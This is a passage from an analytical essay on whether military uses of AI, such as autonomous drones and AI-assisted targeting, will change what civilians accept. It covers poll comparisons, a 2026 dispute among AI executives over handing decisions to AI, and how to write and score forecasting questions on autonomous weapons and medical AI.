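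Comparing the groups will show whether people treat weapons and judges differently, but not whether one affects the other. A question at the end of the registered survey comes closer to testing that, by asking everyone to rate how acceptable autonomous AI would be in ten fields. Because participants are randomly assigned to consider either weapons or judges, any difference between the groups' later ratings would come from the topic they considered. If the weapons group turned out more tolerant of AI in, say, medicine, it would be a small sign that familiarity increases tolerance. Lower tolerance would suggest that people took weapons as a warning, as they did in San Francisco. A few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of war, though, so finding no difference would be little evidence against an effect.

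### From civilian AI to weapons

Current evidence is better for civilian AI influencing military AI than for the reverse. Russia's autonomous drones use off-the-shelf computers, and the American system for selecting targets in Iran ran on a commercial language model. Companies developed both the computers and the model for civilian customers. In the nine-country survey of early 2026, people's general views of AI were the strongest predictor of their support for military AI.

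Arguments also pass from civilian to military uses. People who defend self-driving cars say that a machine with fewer crashes should replace the human driver. American diplomats made a similar argument for autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2018, with civilian deaths in place of crashes. The weakness of the comparison is that drivers and pedestrians both want to avoid a crash, so a lower crash rate is good for everyone, whereas a more accurate weapon is still meant to kill somebody, and its greater accuracy may lead its owner to attack more often.

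Military and civilian uses of AI influence each other, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of military precedents on civilian decisions. The Pentagon, through its research agency DARPA, paid for early driverless vehicles, civilian companies spent years improving the sensors and software, and armies now buy the results. If a police force adopted an autonomous system, the system's engineers might have learned from a carmaker that had learned from DARPA. Saying that the police were following a battlefield precedent would leave out most of that history.

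### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, people publicly debated handing life-and-death decisions to AI, and they could have cited a war. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. Neither Alexandr Wang of Meta nor Sam Altman of OpenAI named Anthropic, but Wang rejected any "handover" of society to AI and Altman said people should keep agency over the future.

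Those in favour of handing over some decisions argued that once statistics show autonomous cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and that similar reasoning applies to curing diseases or preventing disasters. Axios also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February interview that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt.

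Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stood by its story and that Amodei insisted AI remain subject to democratic processes. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he called a terrible idea, and letting it complete a task. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, recounts his examples of tasks, which were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought more autonomy would save many lives in some of these cases, but accepted that some uses might need limits.

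The distinction is sensible but leaves the hardest cases unclassified. Choosing who gets a liver is a task that software can complete, but it is also a small act of government because it applies a public rule about whose need comes first. Selecting a military target is likewise both a task and an act of government. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks, which might have clarified where such decisions fall.

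Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Critics make a similar complaint about armed forces, whose officials promise human control without specifying what the human must know or do. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It mentions national security as a benefit of AI and gives defence against cyberattacks as the example.

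Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described another way people might come to accept a handover. In a lecture at Harvard in October, which The Harvard Crimson (2026) covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, he said there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Bode similarly distinguishes what people are used to from what they think is right. But in Ball's version, people get used to something that has not happened yet, so no precedent is necessary.

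Axios gave the only military example in the reported exchange, recalling Amodei's prediction in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracies if adversaries deployed them first. Nobody is reported to have argued that people should let machines make decisions in hospitals or on the roads because machines had chosen targets in Ukraine or proposed them in Gaza and Iran.

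## How to forecast the spread

A forecast that "battlefield AI will change what civilians accept" can't be scored, because two people who disagreed about it could watch the same events until 2030 and both claim to have been right. Forecasting sites have rules to prevent this. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, under which a clairvoyant should be able to say definitely whether the event happened.

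### A question with a clear answer

"Will AI make civilian life-and-death decisions by 2030?" fails this test because the answer is arguably yes already. Driverless taxis decide when to brake for pedestrians. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock without asking a doctor, and patients have had such devices since the 1980s. A better question names a regulator and a deadline:

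*By 31 December 2030, will the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise for sale a device in which machine-learning software starts, withholds or stops emergency treatment on which a patient's life depends, without a clinician approving that decision?*

Even this leaves borderline cases, which the author should settle before anyone makes a forecast.

| Borderline case | Possible ruling |
|---|---|
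| A defibrillator that follows fixed rules | Doesn't count, because its software did not learn from data |
| A doctor can cancel the decision but has only five seconds | Counts, because the doctor approves nothing |
| A hospital follows an advisory tool without checking it | Doesn't count, because the FDA authorised only advice |
| The FDA allows the device in a clinical trial | Doesn't count, because the device is not on sale |
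| The FDA stops publishing its decisions | Use the manufacturer's official announcement |

The ruling on the doctor with five seconds follows *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Manifold's question counts a strike as autonomous if a person was monitoring the AI but it fired before they intervened. Under the ruling on advisory tools, our question measures what the rule permits, so it would miss a hospital whose staff had stopped checking the tool's advice, and a second question would have to cover what staff do in practice.

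Small differences in wording can decide how a forecasting question resolves. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. The essay *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a more loosely worded question, a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. The bettors needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly" meant.

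Metaculus suggests replacing a broad question with several narrow ones. One companion question could be whether San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, which votes publicly on police equipment, will let an AI system use deadly force without an officer's approval. That seems much less likely than the medical case, so combining the two would hide an important difference. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. "Did the war in Ukraine cause the FDA's decision?" would take longer, since historians could argue about it for years.

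### What happened to earlier military practices

Forecasters often start with a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and work out how often the event happened. Here the class could be military practices that changed how people kill, subdue or save others.

| Military practice | What happened in civilian life |
|---|---|
| Sorting the wounded by need | Emergency departments adopted it |
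| Carrying the wounded by helicopter | American hospitals adopted it in the 1970s, after the wars in Korea and Vietnam |
| Tear gas | Police adopted it after the First World War, and still use it although a treaty now bars it as a method of warfare |
| Mines that their victims trigger | Courts have rejected the nearest equivalent, a gun rigged to fire at intruders |
| Bombing a building from the air | Philadelphia police did it in 1985, killing 11 people, but it did not become police practice |
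| Automatic fire at approaching threats | No known police equivalent |

Three of the six practices spread, which suggests a base rate of 50 per cent, but none of the three lethal ones became routine. A standard correction for small samples adds one success and one failure, which gives a lethal practice an estimated one-in-five chance of becoming routine, though that figure mostly reflects how few cases there are.

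The rigged gun is the closest case to an autonomous weapon. In 1971 Iowa's supreme court upheld damages against a couple whose shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse had shot a trespasser in the leg. Although armies had been laying mines for decades, the court held that owners could not use a device to inflict harm they had no right to inflict in person.

A list of famous cases is biased towards practices that spread. People remember triage, for example, largely because it spread. Suppose that 10 of 50 military practices reached civilian life, and that people remember 9 of those 10 but only 3 of the other 40. Among the remembered cases, the rate of spread would be 9 in 12, or 75 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. The table above has the same weakness. A fairer method would be to draw fifty procedures at random from an army manual from around 1970 and trace what happened to each, so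 that the outcomes don't influence which cases are chosen.

### Adoption is not the same as influence

A base rate helps to estimate whether civilians will adopt a practice, but not how much a military precedent contributes. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of a shift in military norms is 0.8. If the shift happens, civilian adoption by 2030 has a chance of 0.30, and if it does not, 0.25. The overall chance of adoption is then

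0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29.

If a military shift were impossible, the chance of adoption would be 0.25 instead of 0.29, so the possibility of a shift adds only 0.04. A forecaster could correctly think that adoption is fairly likely and that the military precedent hardly matters. If adoption did happen, the chance that it happened only because of the shift would be about 14 per cent (0.04 divided by 0.29). This assumes that a shift never prevents adoption, but it might do so if people treat the military's use as a warning, as San Francisco's protesters did with armed robots.

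The calculation also assumes that the shift alone explains the difference between 0.30 and 0.25, when better technology could be pushing armies and hospitals in the same direction. A similar problem arises with a Forecasting Research Institute panel, whose median expert gave a 1 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The scenarios differ in more than speed, because AI in the rapid one matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute says the comparison only partially identifies the added risk. Anyone forecasting the effect of a military precedent should therefore consider what would have happened if armies had held back but the technology were just as good.

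Scoring cannot easily reveal an effect as small as 0.04, such as the difference between a chance of 0.25 and a chance of 0.29. A single yes-or-no outcome is compatible with either chance. To tell the two apart reliably, a researcher would need the outcomes of more than 900 independent questions of the same kind. Studies designed to isolate cause are more useful than a forecaster's record for estimating the effect of a precedent.

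### Why norms can tip suddenly

Small causes can have large effects on norms. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of a crowd in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

Suppose each person in a group of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 acts first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually everyone acts. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would follow.

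The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. A poll would show almost no difference between the two crowds, yet one riots and the other watches a single person break a window.

For hospitals or governments, a threshold might be the number of similar institutions that must delegate a decision before another will follow. A military precedent could serve as the second adopter that others are waiting for, or it could lower one cautious institution's threshold. It could also have no effect if a larger gap between thresholds stops the spread later on. An average effect of 0.04 may therefore reflect a small chance that the precedent determines whether delegation spreads and a large chance that it changes nothing.

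Finnemore and Sikkink noted that scholars could not predict when norms would tip, and the threshold model helps explain why. A forecaster would need to know almost everyone's threshold, and people may not know their own.

People may conceal their views by saying in public what seems safe or respectable, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Kuran used the idea to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many of those governments' opponents. Once enough people objected openly, it became safer for others to do the same.

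Officers might endorse human control in public while privately regarding it as a formality, or they might keep quiet about misgivings because their commanders want speed. A list experiment can help estimate how many hide their views. Half the officers see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "Human approval of AI-proposed targets is a formality". Each officer reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 per cent agree with the extra statement. If only 15 per cent say so when asked directly, a sudden change in what officers say publicly is more likely than it looks.

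### Opinion series that can be compared

A change in a poll's wording can look like a change in opinion, as two American polls from early 2026 show. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found on 25 February, three days before the war with Iran began, that 79 per cent thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, found on 6 to 8 March that 75 per cent thought such decisions in war should involve "meaningful human judgment". The four-point difference does not establish that support fell in the week AI-assisted bombing began, because the two statements differ and 14 per cent of ARI's respondents chose "not sure".

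In a poll reported by Fox News, 93 per cent of voters chose a human when the only alternative was AI systems alone. About four in ten voters in the same poll were comfortable with autonomous weapons. In ARI's poll, 29 per cent agreed that AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide by themselves to take a life. Each figure is correct, but together they don't show a trend because the questions differed.

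The Quinnipiac University Poll has a comparable series, because it has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The margin of error in March was 3.3 points. If the 2025 poll had a similar margin, chance alone could explain a change of about 5 points, so the rise of 11 is almost certainly real and the fall of 2 may be chance. Much of the rise could have come from people who previously had no opinion. The war with Iran had started three weeks before the March interviews, but the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had also risen, from 56 to 70 per cent, so the war may not explain the rise. The steadiness after March is a little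 more informative, because the disclosure of Ukraine's test and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia both came in those six months and had no visible effect on what Americans expect of AI in daily life.

The March poll also found that 51 per cent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it. Even if AI were proven more accurate at reading medical scans, 81 per cent would want both AI and a human to read theirs, and 3 per cent would rely on AI alone. If Quinnipiac repeated both questions, and opposition to AI targeting fell before reliance on medical AI rose, that would fit carry-over, in which the military precedent causes a civilian change. The opposite order would count against it.

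Questions about general trust in AI are a poor substitute for questions about AI targeting. YouGov found in July 2026 that 22 per cent of adults under 30 trusted AI to make ethical decisions, twice the share among all adults. Yet the youngest adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed AI targeting by 69 per cent to 24, a much wider margin than among the public overall.

### Other indicators

Opinion may change late, so it makes sense to watch rules and practice too. Stop Killer Robots points to a numerical threshold in the CCW. Under Article 8, a state can propose negotiating a protocol, and the UN secretary-general must then ask every party for its view. If 65 or more agree, a negotiating conference goes ahead. In August the campaign counted 66 willing parties, one more than necessary. A state can more easily tell a campaign group that it is willing than put that in writing while Russia and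 the United States object, so the formal replies would be a much better measure of conviction. Even if enough parties agreed to hold a conference, it might not agree on a text.

Professionals may change their minds before the public does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) is part of a project that surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, supports the project, so the wording of the survey questions is worth checking.

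Forecasters can also watch for news about rivals. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Opinion shifted when the question included the premise that another country was already developing them. The experiments on threat did not test this condition.

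Forecasters can also track whether civilian regulators cite military experience with AI, or the reverse. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, warns armed forces against relying only on simulation, because driving on real roads has revealed hidden faults in self-driving cars. In this case, the lesson goes from civilian to military use. Carry-over from the battlefield to civilian life would be easier to believe if transport or health regulators began citing experience with AI weapons in the same way.

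| Indicator | Where to find it | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| CCW parties that formally accept an Article 8 proposal | UN records, and the yearly review by SIPRI | 65 or more: governments will act despite the largest powers' objections |
| Ukraine's rule on autonomous strikes | Defence ministry orders | An exemption for strikes on people: rules are following practice |
| Opposition to AI selecting targets | Quinnipiac, if it repeats the question | A fall while general views of AI stay the same: military attitudes are moving separately |
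| Views of security professionals | Repeated surveys by the Institute for Security and Technology | A shift before the public's: the norm is changing inside institutions first |
| Civilian permission to act without approval | FDA decisions and police equipment policies | Adoption, whatever its cause |
| Civilian officials citing a war | Hearings, court papers and sales brochures | Influence, if the citation came before the decision |

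### Studies that could show cause

When important news breaks during a survey, researchers can compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after. New Scientist published its report on Ukraine's "Terminator mode" test on 10 June 2026. Suppose a pollster had interviewed 600 people in the days before and 400 in the days after. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 6 percentage points, so the survey would detect only a fairly large effect. The comparison would fail if people who answer late differ in other ways from those who answer early, or if other big news broke in the same week.

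Two surveys came close to providing such a test. Interviews for the nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues ran until 2 March, so the last three days overlapped with the start of the war with Iran. But the reports of AI's central role came too late to affect the answers, so the data could show at most the effect of the war itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed on 10 June, the day of the disclosure about Ukraine.

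A randomised experiment can separate the effect of a military precedent from the effect of good performance. One group would read about an accurate AI weapon, a second about a civilian AI system with the same error rate, and a third nothing about AI. All three would then judge the same proposal to let software allocate ambulances. If the first two groups were more accepting than the third by the same amount, people would be responding to good performance, and the military setting would have added nothing. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) shows why the separate groups matter. More respondents supported than opposed AI targeting after reading the US military's statement that AI had helped identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, although they had been more sceptical about AI in war in general. Because the poll was not a randomised experiment, it can't show whether the concrete case or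 the flattering description changed their minds.

To study how a practice spreads between institutions, researchers need an outside event that affects some institutions and not others, like the 2015 recall of police equipment that Lowande studied. If an army adopted AI triage, researchers could compare civilian trauma centres that employ many former military doctors with similar centres that employ few, before and after the change. If the first group moved towards AI triage faster, that would be evidence that staff carried the practice with them. Researchers would have to check that the two groups had been changing at the same pace before the army's change.

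### What forecasters have predicted

Several public forecasting questions concern autonomous weapons. Wombat's Metaculus question, *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, is about small autonomous drones that hunt people and has a deadline of 2035. A 2021 Metaculus question is about whether the United States will join a treaty against autonomous weapons, and a 2025 one is about when a G-20 country will use AI weapons that kill with no human in the loop. Manifold's *Will Google stick to the same red lines as Anthropic* (2026) is about limits set by companies.

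| Event | Forecast and date |
|---|---|
| Slaughterbots kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035 | 68% (late 2024), 80% (October 2025), 75% (2026) |
| The United States signs a treaty banning autonomous weapons before 2031 | 11% (late 2024), 5% (October 2025) |
| A G-20 country fields lethal AI weapons with no human in the loop | Median May 2031, middle half of forecasts April 2029 to July 2037 (2025) |
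| Generative AI carries out a lethal strike by itself before 2027 | 11% (March 2026) |
| Google bars its AI from autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance through 2026 | 54% (May 2026) |

The 75 per cent figure comes from *What happens when war gets automated?*, an article by Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work on these risks. It is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50 per cent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. That implies roughly a 31 per cent chance by 2035 of harm on this scale from any kind of AI, less than half the Metaculus figure for one kind of weapon. The Metaculus question on slaughterbots may let deaths add up over several attacks, which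 would explain part of the gap. Its forecasters may also be more worried. Haiti's police drones have killed far more than 50 people, but those deaths shouldn't count because a pilot steers each drone.

The G-20 forecast already looks out of date. Russia is a member, and if Ukrainian accounts of Russian drones over Kyiv are right, it may have met the condition more than four years before the median date. That depends on whether the condition covers drones that select their own targets only after losing their link.

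Some older questions have resolved, so their forecasts can be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* closed at 38 per cent, and Founders Pledge reports that it resolved "no", for a score of 0.14. Forecasters gave a 17 per cent chance in Metaculus' *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?*, which also resolved "no", for a score of 0.03. They did worse on a question by Anthony (2018) about how many of the ten leading AI companies would promise not to build autonomous weapons. They expected about six, and two did. In all three cases less happened than the forecasts implied, but three questions are far too few to establish a bias.

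Most of these forecasts also come from small groups. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) notes that markets become more accurate as more people bet. Only 17 people had forecast on the G-20 question and 48 on the treaty question, and both Manifold markets had few traders. None of the questions is about whether a military precedent will change a civilian rule. The slaughterbots question comes closest, but it covers killings outside war, which could happen even if no regulator or member of the public accepted them.
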